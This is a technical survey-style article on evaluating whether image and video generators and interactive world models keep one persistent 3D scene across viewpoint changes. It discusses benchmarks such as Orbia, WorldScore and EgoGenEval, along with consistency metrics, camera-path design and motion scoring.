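# Testing whether image and video generators keep one persistent 3D scene when the viewpoint changes

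## What a persistent 3D scene is and why one good view cannot show it

Image and video generators produce pictures or clips from a text prompt, a photograph, or both. Many also let users move the camera to look around the generated place. Tests of 3D scene persistence check whether the resulting views could all show the same place. People who want to use a generator as a game world or as a simulator for training robots need the views to be consistent in this way.

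Suppose we give a generator a photograph of a living room and instruct it to turn the camera right until the room is out of sight, then turn back. Every frame looks like footage of a real room. But when the camera returns, the sofa has become two armchairs and the bookcase stands against a different wall.

Published failures look much like this. In a 30-second camera move that *World-T3* (2026) uses for comparison, the model DreamX-AR first shows a pavilion with a flat roof and later shows the same pavilion with a pointed one. The slim blue base of a lamp post later appears as a broad purple pedestal. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight interactive video models by moving the camera away and back. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 had the best average scores, but in some of its videos the scene was visibly different when the camera returned.

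The loss can also be gradual. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Long, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the image model Gemini-3-Pro-Image for three successive camera moves through an indoor scene, using each output as the next input. The second and third moves were almost exactly the requested size, but the score for keeping the scene's objects, layout and appearance, where 1 is best, fell from 0.61 to 0.40 to 0.15 over the three moves.

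### One scene behind all the views

The scene state of a depicted place consists of the facts about it that do not depend on the camera: which objects exist, and their shape, position and condition. A camera pose is the position and viewing direction of the camera. Views $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are consistent if there exist one scene $S$ and camera poses $c_1, \dots, c_n$ such that

$$x_i = \mathrm{render}(S, c_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

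Here "render" means any process that turns a scene and a pose into an image, including photography. The scene $S$ only has to exist, even if it is unknown or differs from the one the user had in mind.

This definition is older than the current generators. *Consistent sets of lines with no colorful incidence* (Bukh, Goaoc and colleagues, 2018) takes it from earlier work by Trager and colleagues and simplifies it to silhouettes, ignoring colour. A set of images is then consistent exactly when some set of points in space projects onto each of them.

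Every pair of views can agree even when no single 3D scene could produce all of them. Divide a box into eight cells, two along each axis, and give each cell coordinates $(u, v, w)$ that are 0 or 1. Three cameras look along the three axes, and each sees a silhouette of two diagonal squares. The first silhouette requires $u = v$ for every filled cell, the second requires $v = w$, and the third requires $u \neq w$. Any two of these silhouettes have an object that casts both. For example, filling (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) satisfies the first two. No object casts all three, because $u = v = w$ contradicts $u \neq w$. Bukh and colleagues prove that the problem also occurs with more cameras. For any $k$ of at least three, they construct sight lines from $k+1$ cameras that agree for every choice of $k$ cameras, although no single point in space lies on a sight line from all of them. If the silhouettes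 are convex, agreement among every three guarantees agreement among all. Furnished rooms are not convex, so an evaluator has to check the whole set of views as well as the pairs.

Taken literally, the definition is also satisfied when a model returns the input image $n$ times and all the poses are set equal. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, want such repeated images scored as inconsistent because they do not define a scene from multiple views. One could equally call them consistent but worthless as evidence, and separately require that the camera moved. This requirement matters in practice, since *MemoBench* (2026) reports that near-static output, in which the camera hardly moves although the user requested motion, inflates the consistency scores of models without camera conditioning.

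The colours of $S$ need limits too. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a learned scene representation in which a point's colour may change with viewing direction, as it does on shiny surfaces. *NeRF++* (2020) points out that if this change is unrestricted, any wrong shape can explain a given set of photographs. For example, if the scene is modelled as a sphere and each point on it sends each camera the colour that camera recorded, the sphere reproduces every photograph but generally fails for a new camera. Usable tests therefore assume that a surface looks roughly the same from nearby directions, and some hold back a few views to catch wrong shapes that fit the other views.

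So far $S$ has been static. In a scene with events it becomes $S(t)$, and consistency no longer requires everything to stay the same. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, use the example of a cat that should jump onto a bed while the camera is turned away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. In generated videos it may still be on the floor, have vanished, or have split into duplicates. Sometimes the cat never leaves the frame, because the model moves it along with the camera. Most tests in this field use static scenes, where the correct answer is simpler and current generators already fail.

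### Why plausible single views can disagree

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical image generation task as one-shot distribution matching, in which a model samples a plausible-looking image for a given prompt. A model can do this perfectly and still fail to depict a scene.

In a photograph of a kitchen table, a cereal box hides a mug. Given what the photograph shows, the mug is equally likely to be red or blue. A generator produces one view from the left of the box and one from the right, and the mug is visible in both. If it samples the two views independently, the outcomes are as follows.

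| Mug in left view | Mug in right view | Probability with one scene | Probability with independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| blue | blue | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| red | blue | 0 | 1/4 |
| blue | red | 0 | 1/4 |

In both columns, the mug in any single view is red half the time and blue half the time, so no test of single views, however good, can tell the two generators apart. But when the independent generator produces two views, the mug's colour differs between them in half of all trials. With five views, the mug is the same colour throughout in only 1 trial out of 16. With two views and ten such hidden details, every detail matches in only 1 trial out of 1,024.

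In general terms, the correct joint distribution of two views, given the input, is

$$p(x_1, x_2) = \sum_S p(S)\, p(x_1 \mid S)\, p(x_2 \mid S),$$

whereas independent sampling gives $p(x_1)\,p(x_2)$. The two coincide when $S$ is certain, and normally differ when it is not. *Novel View Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2022) made this argument with a photograph of the back of a person's head. Many faces could be on the other side, so a model that samples front views one at a time should produce different faces, especially if it has learned the data distribution perfectly. Better training on single views does not remove the fault.

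The remedy is to let views depend on one another. *SyncDreamer* (2023) learned the joint distribution of a fixed set of views, and its denoising processes for the separate views exchange information at every step. Another option is to generate views in sequence and condition each on all earlier ones. This is exact by the definition of conditional probability, but it takes a lot of computation. *View-Consistent 3D Scene Editing via Dual-Path Structural Correspondense and Semantic Continuity* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore conditions each edited view on only the previous edited view. That is reasonable for neighbouring views that overlap, and the editor also receives a rendering of the original scene. A generator that has only the last frame can lose details once they are hidden. If the camera sees a red mug, moves until the box hides it, and moves on until the mug reappears, the middle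 frame contains no information about the mug's colour, so the generator has to guess it again in the third.

Sending the camera away and back tests this dependence. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that always makes mugs red will match the mug's color across views without carrying anything from one view to the next. It is also harder to tell whether a model holds a scene internally than whether its views match. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe today's world models as samplers of conditional distributions rather than solvers of physical evolution. They say this is why objects appear or vanish without cause.

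### Three questions about a generated video

*Orbia* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 720 exploration cases in indoor and outdoor scenes, splits consistency into three questions, each judged against a different reference.

Input preservation measures whether the output keeps what the input image showed as the camera moves. The references are the input image and a recorded view of the same place from a second pose. Surfaces visible only from the second pose do not count. Part of the score comes from anchors, which are distinctive static objects or structures that annotators mark for separate scoring. A typical anchor fills about 5% of the input image, so an average over the whole frame would barely change if the anchor disappeared.

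Generated-content persistence concerns regions that the input did not show. No recording can serve as the reference, because many different contents would have been acceptable. The evaluator instead compares the model's first generated view of a region with its view on a revisit, when the camera returns after leaving. LoopBench, the benchmark in *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026), uses this method, so it needs no outside video.

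3D self-consistency means that the generated views agree with one 3D scene, whether or not it is the requested scene. The evaluator uses only the generated video.

A clip can have one of these properties and lack another. A clip that replaces the living room with a church in its first second and then shows the church without errors has almost perfect 3D self-consistency but no input preservation. Another clip may keep the living room intact while the hallway next to it looks different on each visit. Across the world models in *Orbia*, those that ranked high on input preservation in short videos also tended to rank high on generated-content persistence, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Within a single model, the correlation across cases averaged only 0.35, so a clip that keeps the input scene may well lose what the model added. All three properties are also separate from camera control, which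 is how closely the generated camera motion matches the request, because a model can generate a coherent room while moving the camera along the wrong path.

The split depends on knowing what the input fixes. A photograph fixes the colours, outlines and arrangement in the frame of the surfaces it shows. It does not fix absolute size, since a doll's house and a full-sized one can give the same picture, so scoring methods usually rescale depth before comparing it. A text description or additional photographs can fix more, and Long and colleagues supply up to three additional photographs. The model may invent the rest, such as the back of the sofa, the wall behind the camera or whatever lies round the corner. What the input shows still narrows the choice, because half a window at the edge of the frame needs another half. Once invented content has appeared, later views must match it. Red and blue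 are both correct for the first view of the mug, but the second view must show the same colour as the first.

### The generators under test

Image editors take a picture and an instruction such as "move forward by 0.3 m" and return one new picture. To test a longer path, the evaluator feeds each output back in. Long and colleagues tested systems such as GPT-Image-2 and Qwen-Image-Edit this way. They also tested multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images, and video models, for which they scored only the final frame.

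Text- and image-to-video models, such as Seedance 2.5 and Kling 3.0, return a whole clip. *Orbia* gives them the requested camera path only as a written instruction, which puts them at a disadvantage in camera control.

"World model" has several meanings in AI research, but here it means a video generator that a user steers through a scene with actions such as "forward" and "turn left" or with explicit camera poses. Genie 3 and HY-WorldPlay are examples. These models usually generate video piece by piece, so they must carry earlier content into later pieces. According to *AgiWorld* (2026), existing systems condition each new piece on recent frames, on a compressed history, or on past views chosen because their cameras overlapped with the current one.

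Some systems go further and store explicit 3D geometry. Gen3C keeps a 3D cache of what it has shown and renders it from the requested camera pose to guide the next frames. In its demonstration film, *Any Time, Any Space* (2026) reconstructs a living room from its first appearance, records where a character put down his mug, and uses that record to generate the room when the film returns to it. The sofa, throw and mug are all still in place. *Oneira* (2026) keeps object positions in a table. In its comparison, MiniMax-H3, LingBot-World v2 and YUME 1.5 all changed the scene when the camera turned, while Oneira kept a campfire from relighting after it had been put out. Both examples are the developers' own showcases, so they are weak evidence of how often the methods work.

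Stored geometry does not guarantee persistence, because a learned model may still generate the final frames and can contradict the geometry. Three of the five best world models in *Orbia* use explicit geometry, but Lu and colleagues found that SolarWM-H3, which does not, scored highest on generated-content persistence, with 70.28 out of 100. Voyager, which uses explicit geometry, scored lowest of the 19 world models, with 43.72.

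### Depth, reconstruction and image similarity

Evaluators score these outputs with a few tools from computer vision. A depth map records the distance from the camera to the surface seen at each pixel. Combining a pixel's depth with the camera pose gives a point in space, and doing this for every pixel gives a point cloud. Reprojection means projecting one of these points into a second camera to find where the same surface should appear in the second view. It fails under occlusion, when another surface blocks the point in the second view, so evaluators have to detect and exclude these points. In the reverse case, disocclusion, a surface hidden in the first image comes into view, so the first image has nothing to compare it with.

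The absolute relative error is a common measure of how much a depth $\hat d$ differs from a reference depth $d$. It is the average of $|\hat d - d| / d$ over pixels. Generated videos normally come without depth or reliable camera poses, so evaluators estimate both with a neural network such as Depth Anything 3, whose errors affect the score.

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft ellipsoids, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. To render a view, it projects them into the camera and blends them in order of depth. Building a Gaussian scene from some of the generated views gives a concrete candidate for $S$ to test against the remaining views.

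The simplest measure for comparing two images directly is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals $10 \log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. Twenty decibels means a typical error of 10% of the brightness range. The best average that Si and colleagues measured for returns to a view already seen was 16.8 decibels, a typical error of roughly 14%. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between two images in the features of a neural network, and follows human judgements of similarity more closely. A lower LPIPS means the images are more similar.

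All three measures need a reference from nearly the same viewpoint. Moving the camera a few centimetres lowers PSNR even if the scene is intact. Features from DINO, a network trained on images without labels, tolerate such shifts better. Evaluators compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. But DINO similarity can also stay high when the general content returns with different textures and details. On *Orbia*'s scales, where 100 is best for every measure, MiniMax-H3 scored 77.27 for DINO similarity between visits from different viewpoints and 17.32 for LPIPS between visits from the same viewpoint.

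*MEt3R* (2025) combined several of these tools into a score that needs neither reference images nor known camera poses. The method reconstructs the geometry of two views, uses that geometry to project DINO features from one view into the other, and measures how much the features differ.

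## Choosing the scenes and camera paths

A test case needs a starting image, a camera path and a record of what the correct views would contain. The source of the scene determines how good that record can be. It also affects how likely the scene is to be in a model's training data.

### Where the scenes come from

Scanned rooms give the strongest evidence about real places. ScanNet++, a collection of indoor scans, combines colour frames with sensor depth, calibrated cameras and a mesh in which each object has a label. An evaluator can use the mesh to compute which surfaces are visible from any position, including those the camera never occupied. The depth has gaps and is unreliable at the edges of the mesh and on transparent objects. Scans are also scarce. ScanNet++ supplies only 60 of the 480 short cases in *Orbia* and none of the minute-long ones.

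Ordinary video covers far more of the world, but software has to estimate its depth and camera poses, so even the camera paths that researchers treat as ground truth are often estimates. *GAD* (2026), which trains video generators to be more consistent, takes its camera paths for the RealEstate10K videos from COLMAP, a program that estimates camera poses by matching features across frames. It then uses Depth Anything 3 to set the scale of the camera movement.

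Errors in estimated depth do the most harm when the camera moves far. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *UniView* that projecting points from an estimated depth map into a distant view smears foreground textures across the background and leaves surfaces visible that should face away from the camera. They were building a generator, but an evaluator who projects reference images this way gets the same faults and may mark a correct frame as wrong. To address these faults, they project the points into the new view and back, and keep only those that pass this round-trip check.

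Testers can also film scenes themselves, which lets them choose the landmark and the camera movement. No model can have trained on the footage before they publish it, but the depth values for it are still estimates. Lu and colleagues used the same network, Depth Anything 3, to annotate their own recordings and to measure the generated videos. If the network makes the same mistake on both, the errors cancel and the score is better than it should be.

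Simulation gives exact depth, camera poses and object labels for every frame. Lu and colleagues rendered their simulated scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine. For short videos, camera-control scores were highest in these scenes, at 63.6 for world models and 37.1 for text- and image-to-video models. The researchers suggest that the regular simulated paths are easier to follow, so testing only on simulated scenes might overstate how well a model controls the camera.

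Generated images can show any place in any style, but no second view or depth map of the place exists. The evaluator can therefore check only whether the output follows the requested camera path, preserves what the input image shows, and stays consistent across views.

### Scenes the model may have seen in training

Public video is the source most likely to overlap with training data. *Orbia* takes 134 of its 480 short cases from SpatialVID, a large video collection. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), the predecessor of a model that *Orbia* tests, used the high-definition part of SpatialVID for training. *Worldscape-MoE* (2026) used both SpatialVID and Sekai, another of *Orbia*'s sources.

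Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SolarWM*, trained the top-ranked model in *Orbia* on 1.43 million clips from ten datasets. The two papers share a project leader and several authors. That is no evidence of unfair treatment, but it is a good reason to check whether the training clips overlap with *Orbia*'s test scenes. The check should be possible, because Huang and colleagues promise to release the whole corpus with a record of each clip's source.

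Overlap between the test scenes and the training data could inflate the persistence scores in particular, because a model that has memorised what lies round a corner can reproduce it without using the views from the camera's first visit.

Developers can hold out whole scenes from training, as *WorldForge V2* (2026) does, but this only keeps the scenes out of their own training data. For testing other people's models, the safest scenes are those made after the models came out. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for judging robot videos, includes such clips and acknowledges that outsiders cannot inspect the training data of closed models.

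Testers can instead report results for familiar and unfamiliar sources separately. *Thinking with Novel Views* (2026) divides its 168 view pairs this way, with one source from the same dataset as the training data and three from elsewhere. *OneWorld* (2026), by contrast, replaced the outdoor images in an existing benchmark because they differed too much from its training data. That is understandable for a model with a small training set, but it makes the result less informative about unfamiliar places.

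### How Orbia builds a case

Each case in *Orbia* starts from two frames of the same place. The first is the input image. The second, called the query view, is hidden from the model and shows the place from another pose on the requested camera path. Software searches for pairs of frames whose difference in position and direction suits one of six kinds of path.

To find anchors, a vision-language model looks at five frames and proposes three to eight static landmarks as candidates. Its instructions rule out people, trees, moving objects and anything easily confused with its neighbours. SAM3, a segmentation model, then outlines each candidate independently in the two views. For SpatialVID, the outlined region must cover between 0.3% and 50% of the image, with at least 85% of the region in one connected piece. Tracking the object through the frames between the two views must produce outlines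 that overlap the independent ones by at least 0.8, where 1 is identical.

The software also projects the anchor's surface from the input into the query view and keeps only the points where the depths match. This excludes, for example, the back of a cart that was visible only from the front in the input.

A smooth path then runs through both poses and returns to the start, with checks that it does not pass through walls. On the way it must show the same new region twice. To find such a region, the software divides the scene's surfaces into small cells. Let $V_0$ be the cells visible in the input, and $V_i$ and $V_j$ those visible on two later visits. The usable region is

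$$S = (V_i \cap V_j) \setminus N_r(V_0),$$

where $N_r(V_0)$ contains all cells within a distance $r$ of a cell that the input shows. The margin $r$ keeps a thin strip beside the input's edge from counting as new. The calculation uses the original scene, however, and the model may invent a different one. If it puts a wall where the real place has an open doorway, the two generated visits may share less than the calculation predicts.

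Finally, an automatic score sets the order in which reviewers look at the public-video cases. Of its 70 points, 35 are for the anchor, 20 for camera motion, 10 for the revisit and 5 for image sharpness. Reviewers can replace an anchor, choose another query frame or reject the case. Annotation and review took more than 300 hours.

Software narrowed 110,406 public videos and scans to 10,944 candidates and then to a varied pool of 881, which yielded 240 final cases. Another 60 came from 85 of the team's own recordings and 180 from 365 simulated videos, for a total of 480 short cases. Each short case lasts about 22 seconds and has one revisit. Half of them also have a minute-long version with the same input and anchors but three revisits, which adds 240 long cases. The median time between paired visits is 8.5 seconds in the short cases and 29.5 seconds in the long ones.

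The filters remove crowds, heavy traffic, fog and open countryside without distinctive buildings, so the scores measure performance in fairly tidy, static places with clear landmarks. A model that scores well could still fail in other settings, such as a forest.

### What the six paths test

The paths differ mainly in how far they turn and move the camera. The table gives the median difference between the input and query poses. Shifts are in each source's own distance units, so they are only roughly comparable across sources.

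| Path | Turn | Shift | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 1.1° | 1.36 | whether objects grow and shrink as their distance requires |
| Lateral return | 5.4° | 1.47 | relative depth, and surfaces that pass behind others |
| Yaw return | 31.3° | 0.02 | memory of content that has left the frame |
| Arc return | 11.6° | 1.57 | the sides of objects as position and direction both change |
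| Orbit | 47.5° | 1.26 | the shape of one anchor and its place among its neighbours |
| Peek-and-return | 11.2° | 0.75 | memory of a region past an anchor, seen on two excursions |

Sideways movement produces parallax, which means that near objects shift further across the image than distant ones. If the camera moves sideways by $b$ without turning, a point at depth $Z$ shifts by

$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

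pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Take an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, so that $f = 640$. Moving half a metre shifts a chair two metres away by 160 pixels and a wall eight metres away by 40. A generator that shifts both by 100 pixels has drawn a flat backdrop, however good each frame looks.

When the camera only rotates in place, each point's movement in the image depends on its direction from the camera, not its depth. A panorama painted on the inside of a sphere would therefore pass the test. Yaw paths are good tests of memory, but they cannot reveal wrong depth.

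When the camera moves forward, how much larger an object looks depends on its depth. After one metre, the chair looks twice as large and the wall only 14% larger. But the camera sees the scene from nearly the same side throughout, and most of what it sees up close was already visible in the input.

### Which paths are hardest

Orbits were the hardest of the six camera paths for world models in short videos. Lu and colleagues report that average control scores fell from 62.41 on forward-backward paths to 53.15 on orbits. Orbits also had the lowest scores for input preservation (61.83) and generated-content persistence (60.97). For text- and image-to-video models, control scores fell from 44.05 to 12.95, although visual quality stayed between 76.70 and 77.94 on all six paths. A written instruction for an orbit has to describe both a curved movement and a simultaneous matching turn, which probably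 explains part of the drop.

A camera path that moves out and then retraces itself can understate 3D inconsistency, because the model can succeed by replaying its earlier frames in reverse. It never has to generate the back of a sofa, for example, or what the sofa hides when seen from behind. The return frames can match the outward frames perfectly even if the outward frames were inconsistent with one another. An orbit keeps revealing new surfaces and hiding old ones, and all of them have to fit the same object. Paths that return to the same pose are still suitable for memory tests such as LoopBench.

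On minute-long videos, peek-and-return was the most revealing path. World models had their highest control score on it (55.09) but their lowest generated-content persistence (37.32), meaning the camera returned to the right place but the content there had changed.

Video length affected persistence more than path shape did, though. In short videos, persistence was 66.21 on forward-backward paths, about five points higher than on orbits. In minute-long videos, it was 40.96 on forward-backward paths. The comparison between lengths is also better controlled, because the long cases reuse scenes from the short ones, while each path has its own set of cases. Some of the difference between orbits and forward-backward paths may therefore come from the scenes.

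### WorldScore's choices

*WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a different task, extending a world from one scene to the next. Each step specifies the current scene, a description of the next scene, and a layout, which consists of a camera path and a written version of that path. For example, a model might have to start in a living room and pull the camera back into a garden. Models that accept camera poses receive the exact path, and the others receive text such as "camera moves left".

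The benchmark has 3,000 examples, far more than *Orbia*. Duan and colleagues collected images from existing datasets and the photo site Unsplash, and removed those that were dark, repetitive or taken at extreme angles. They kept 1,000 for static scenes, 100 in each of ten categories. They then used an image generator to make a counterpart to each in one of seven styles, such as anime or ink painting. The remaining 1,000 examples, half of them stylized, test moving objects. Each step in a static scene uses one of eight randomly assigned camera movements. A fifth of the static examples continue through three new scenes.

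WorldScore can include such varied scenes, even ink paintings, because its only geometric reference is the camera path, so it needs no depth maps. This also makes it a weaker test of persistence. It measures 3D consistency between consecutive frames, so a room that changes slowly can score well, and none of its paths test whether a place is still the same when the camera returns to it.

The input format also affects the comparison between models. The best video model scored 40.22 for camera control, while Text2Room, which builds an explicit 3D scene, scored 94.01. Only Text2Room received exact camera poses, so the gap reflects differences in input as well as differences between the models.

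### Practical rules

Two views should share enough surface to compare but differ enough that a generator fails if it just copies the input. For simulated scenes, Lu and colleagues require that surfaces visible in the input make up at least 40% of the anchor in the query view. When the camera only turns, a tester can calculate the overlap in advance. A camera with a 90° field of view still shows about 60% of the original picture after turning 31°, and none of it after turning 90°. Partial overlap works well for testing whether the generator preserves the input, but in a memory test the region should leave the view completely before the camera returns to it.

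The minimum camera movement should depend on the distance to the scene, since moving half a metre changes a view of a kitchen a great deal and a view of a mountain hardly at all. A tester could use the parallax formula to convert camera movement into pixels and require, for example, that the nearest object shift by at least a tenth of the image width more than the background. Several teams already select for large movements. *PixWorld* (2026) uses only clips with a wide range of camera poses, and Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Any 3D Scene is Worth 1K Tokens*, chose paths with substantial motion in each of their 358 test scenes. Asking for a large movement does not guarantee one, since Duan and colleagues found that image-to-video models tend to stay near the input viewpoint.

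Static scenes are the better starting point. If the camera and the objects both move, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether a chair in a new place was moved during the scene or misplaced by the generator. WorldScore avoids this problem by fixing the camera whenever objects move. A test like the one with the cat and the bed needs both camera and object motion, so it also needs a script of the expected events.

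The number of cases matters less than the number of independent scenes. *WorldForge V2* has 200 test cases, but they are five random paths through each of 40 scenes. *Orbia*'s 180 simulated cases come from 48 environments. If $n$ cases come in groups of $m$ per scene, and results within a scene have correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

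independent cases. With 200 cases, five per scene and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 67.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Suppose all models run on the same cases, and the difference between two of them varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 36 independent cases are enough for an average difference of five points to be twice its standard error, but a one-point difference needs 900. SolarWM-H3 and Lyra2, the two best world models in *Orbia* for generated-content persistence, are 0.03 points apart, too small a difference to detect with any realistic number of cases.

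## Asking for a new viewpoint and checking that the camera moved

Long and colleagues measured how well a generator would score on EgoGenEval, the benchmark that included the Gemini-3-Pro-Image example, if it returned its input unchanged. Returning the starting photograph at every step scored 0.60 out of 1 for preserving the scene, the same as GPT-Image-2, the best of the 16 models they ranked. Comparing the output with a real photograph of the target view does not reliably detect this copying either. The editor Step1X-Edit produced the images closest to the target photographs, on a measure that combines PSNR and LPIPS, but it also had the lowest motion score because it hardly moved the camera. The views in EgoGenEval overlap by 35% to 85%, so the old image already contains much of what belongs in the new one.

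An evaluator should measure the camera's movement before reading any consistency score. *WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) excludes frozen videos from its score for consistency between neighbouring frames and penalises them in its motion scores instead.

### Text, actions and exact poses

Users can request a camera movement in three ways, and *WorldRoamBench* (2026) gives examples of each. Matrix-Game 3.0 and HY-World 1.5 take keyboard commands such as W for forward. LingBot-World and Lyra 2.0 take a camera path as a sequence of poses. Yume 1.5 takes written instructions.

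Written instructions can be ambiguous, since "the left side" of a person may mean the person's left or the viewer's. A key press gives the camera movement a clear direction but no fixed size, and *EchoWM* (2026) points out that its meaning usually depends on a particular controller or environment. An exact camera pose specifies the angle, but the model may use its own unit of distance.

Evaluators write an adapter for each model to send them all along the same path. *WorldExam* (2026) starts from an ordered list of simple movements, such as moving forward and then panning right. Its adapters turn the list into a camera path, a sequence of key presses or a written prompt. Lu and colleagues used adapters to run 27 models on *Orbia*'s paths.

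Requesting the same camera movement from different models is difficult because their step sizes differ. In the *StrideWorld* (2026) settings, one action turns the camera by 2° for Lyra 2.0, 3° for HY-World 1.5 and 5° for EVOKE. Distances are even harder to match because the numbers that go into a model cannot be read as metres. For AlayaWorld, one action forward is 1.27 input units and one action sideways is 0.0846.

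Some interfaces cannot express certain camera movements. *WorldPlay*, the interactive version of HY-World 1.5, accepts poses as a short string, but *Action Forcing* (2026) reports that this string cannot combine moving and turning. The researchers had to send diagonal movements through a second input format. For another model, WorldCam, they fixed the step sizes before the benchmark and used them for every scene, which prevents anyone from tuning the adapter to improve a model's results. *WMEval* (2026) matches the meaning and duration of each action across models, and tests each model only on movements its interface supports.

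Evaluators disagree about whether to equalise step sizes. Xu and colleagues send the same commands to ten models and let each move at its native scale. This is what a user would experience, but it is an unfair test of memory. With *StrideWorld*'s settings, the requested turn over 18 turning actions is 90° for EVOKE but only 36° for Lyra 2.0. At a 90° field of view, only EVOKE's turn moves the whole original picture out of view. A comparison of persistence should use the same angle for every model, or group results by the angle each model actually turned.

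### Measuring movement in a video

Moving the camera to the right and turning it to the right both make the picture slide to the left. Xu and colleagues tell them apart by parallax. They measure optical flow, which is how far each point in the image shifts between frames, and estimate the depth $Z$ of each point. For small movements the horizontal shift is

$$u = f\,t_x \cdot \frac{1}{Z} - f\,\omega_y,$$

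where $f$ is the focal length, $t_x$ the sideways speed and $\omega_y$ the turning speed. Plotting $u$ against $1/Z$ gives a straight line. Its slope shows how much the camera moved sideways, and its height at $1/Z = 0$ shows how much it turned.

The benchmark has 500 cases, each 20 to 60 seconds long, and four motion scores. Direction accuracy measures whether the camera moves the right way, and direction purity measures whether it moves only that way. If the command is to move left and the camera also creeps forward, it scores well on accuracy but badly on purity. Response latency is the time until a new command takes effect, and motion stability drops when the movement stutters or fades. The models that responded fastest were often the least stable. Some followed commands to move almost perfectly but barely responded to commands to turn, a difference that a single average over the path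 would have hidden.

Xu and colleagues avoid camera-pose estimators because these assume a rigid scene, which a failing generator does not produce. The objection is fair, but their own method still depends on estimated depth and measures only relative amounts of motion. Checking whether the camera turned by the requested 20° requires an estimate in degrees, which usually means estimating the pose.

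### EgoGenEval's requests

EgoGenEval does this for still images. Long and colleagues took pairs of real views from 771 scanned or simulated indoor scenes and converted the measured camera movement between each pair into a text request. Each request names one of four movements (forward or backward, sideways, turning, tilting) with a direction and a size. Forward, backward and sideways movements range from 0.15 to 1.2 m, turns from 8° to 45° and tilts from 6° to 25°. Every request follows a fixed template, so no model gets an advantage from better wording.

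The 1,400 cases have 2,360 target views. 800 cases have a single step, 360 have a chain of three steps, and 240 have a cycle that goes out and back. Each step in a chain or cycle is a new request, and the model has no record of the earlier conversation. Half the cases include only the current view, and the rest add one to three other photographs of the same scene.

The 16 ranked models receive images and text but no camera poses. Two other models, HY-WorldMirror-2.0 and LingBot-World, receive the exact camera path and serve as references.

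### How the motion score treats direction and size

To score a step, Long and colleagues use Depth Anything 3 to estimate the camera movement between the starting image and the generated one. The estimate has no dependable unit of length, so they also run the network on the real pair of views, which are a known distance apart. If it puts the real views 0.3 m apart when the known distance is 0.6 m, they double the distance it estimates for every model on that step.

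Let $a^*$ be the correct movement along the requested axis and $\hat a$ the estimated one, both with a sign for direction. The Camera Motion Grounding score of the step is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{|\hat a - a^*|}{\max(|a^*|, \epsilon)}}, \qquad g = \frac{d\,(1+q)}{2},$$

where $d$ is 1 if the direction is right and 0 otherwise. The constant $\epsilon$, 0.1 m or 5°, prevents division by very small numbers. No request in the benchmark is that small, so in practice $q$ depends on the error as a fraction of the request.

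For a requested turn of 20° to the right, the scores are as follows.

| Turn in the output | $q$ | Score $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20° right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10° right | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1° right | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 40° right | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1° left | 0.49 | 0 |
| 20° left | 0.33 | 0 |

The motion score depends far more on the direction of a turn than on its size. A model asked to turn 20° loses only 0.24 points if it turns 1° in the correct direction, but it loses a further 0.76 if it turns 1° in the opposite direction. An estimator can easily be wrong by a degree or two, so the score of an almost motionless output depends partly on luck. This is probably why returning the starting photograph scores 0.18 for motion instead of 0.

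Ranking the 16 models by direction alone gives almost the same order as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.997. On single steps, the video model Kling-2.1 scored 0.75 and GPT-Image-2 scored 0.74. Kling moved the camera the right way more often, in 96% of cases against 89%. But when the direction was right, GPT-Image-2 came closer to the requested size. Its average $q$ was 0.66, which corresponds to an error of about 52%, while Kling's was 0.56, or about 78%. For a robot simulator that needs the camera in the right place, GPT-Image-2 may be the better choice despite its slightly lower score.

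*GenSpace* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested requests such as moving the camera 1 m to the left, and already identified following measured amounts as a core weakness of image generators. Its rule for scoring distance is stricter than EgoGenEval's, with full marks for errors up to 33% and none above 44%. If applied to the size of a camera movement, this rule would give a half-sized step 0, whereas EgoGenEval gives it 0.83. However, it would also give 0 when the camera didn't move at all, so it is better to report direction and size separately, as Long and colleagues also do in their detailed results.

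### Most models move too little

Long and colleagues divided the requests into small, medium and large thirds. The table shows averages over the 16 models, and its last three columns cover only outputs in which the camera moved in the right direction.

| Request | Right direction | More than 20% too little | Within 20% | More than 20% too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 56.5% | 61.1% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
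| Medium shift | 60.9% | 68.9% | 9.3% | 21.8% |
| Large shift | 61.0% | 70.7% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| Small rotation | 66.3% | 56.1% | 10.6% | 33.3% |
| Medium rotation | 65.5% | 59.5% | 13.7% | 26.8% |
| Large rotation | 65.9% | 68.0% | 13.3% | 18.7% |

For medium and large requests, between 59.5% and 70.7% of the outputs that moved in the right direction fell short of the requested size by more than 20%. The paper's main text presents these figures as covering all misses of more than 20%, but the breakdown shows that they leave out overshoots. With overshoots included, 86% to 91% missed by that much. The models got the direction right for only 66.3% of the small rotations, compared with 52.5% for always guessing the more common direction.

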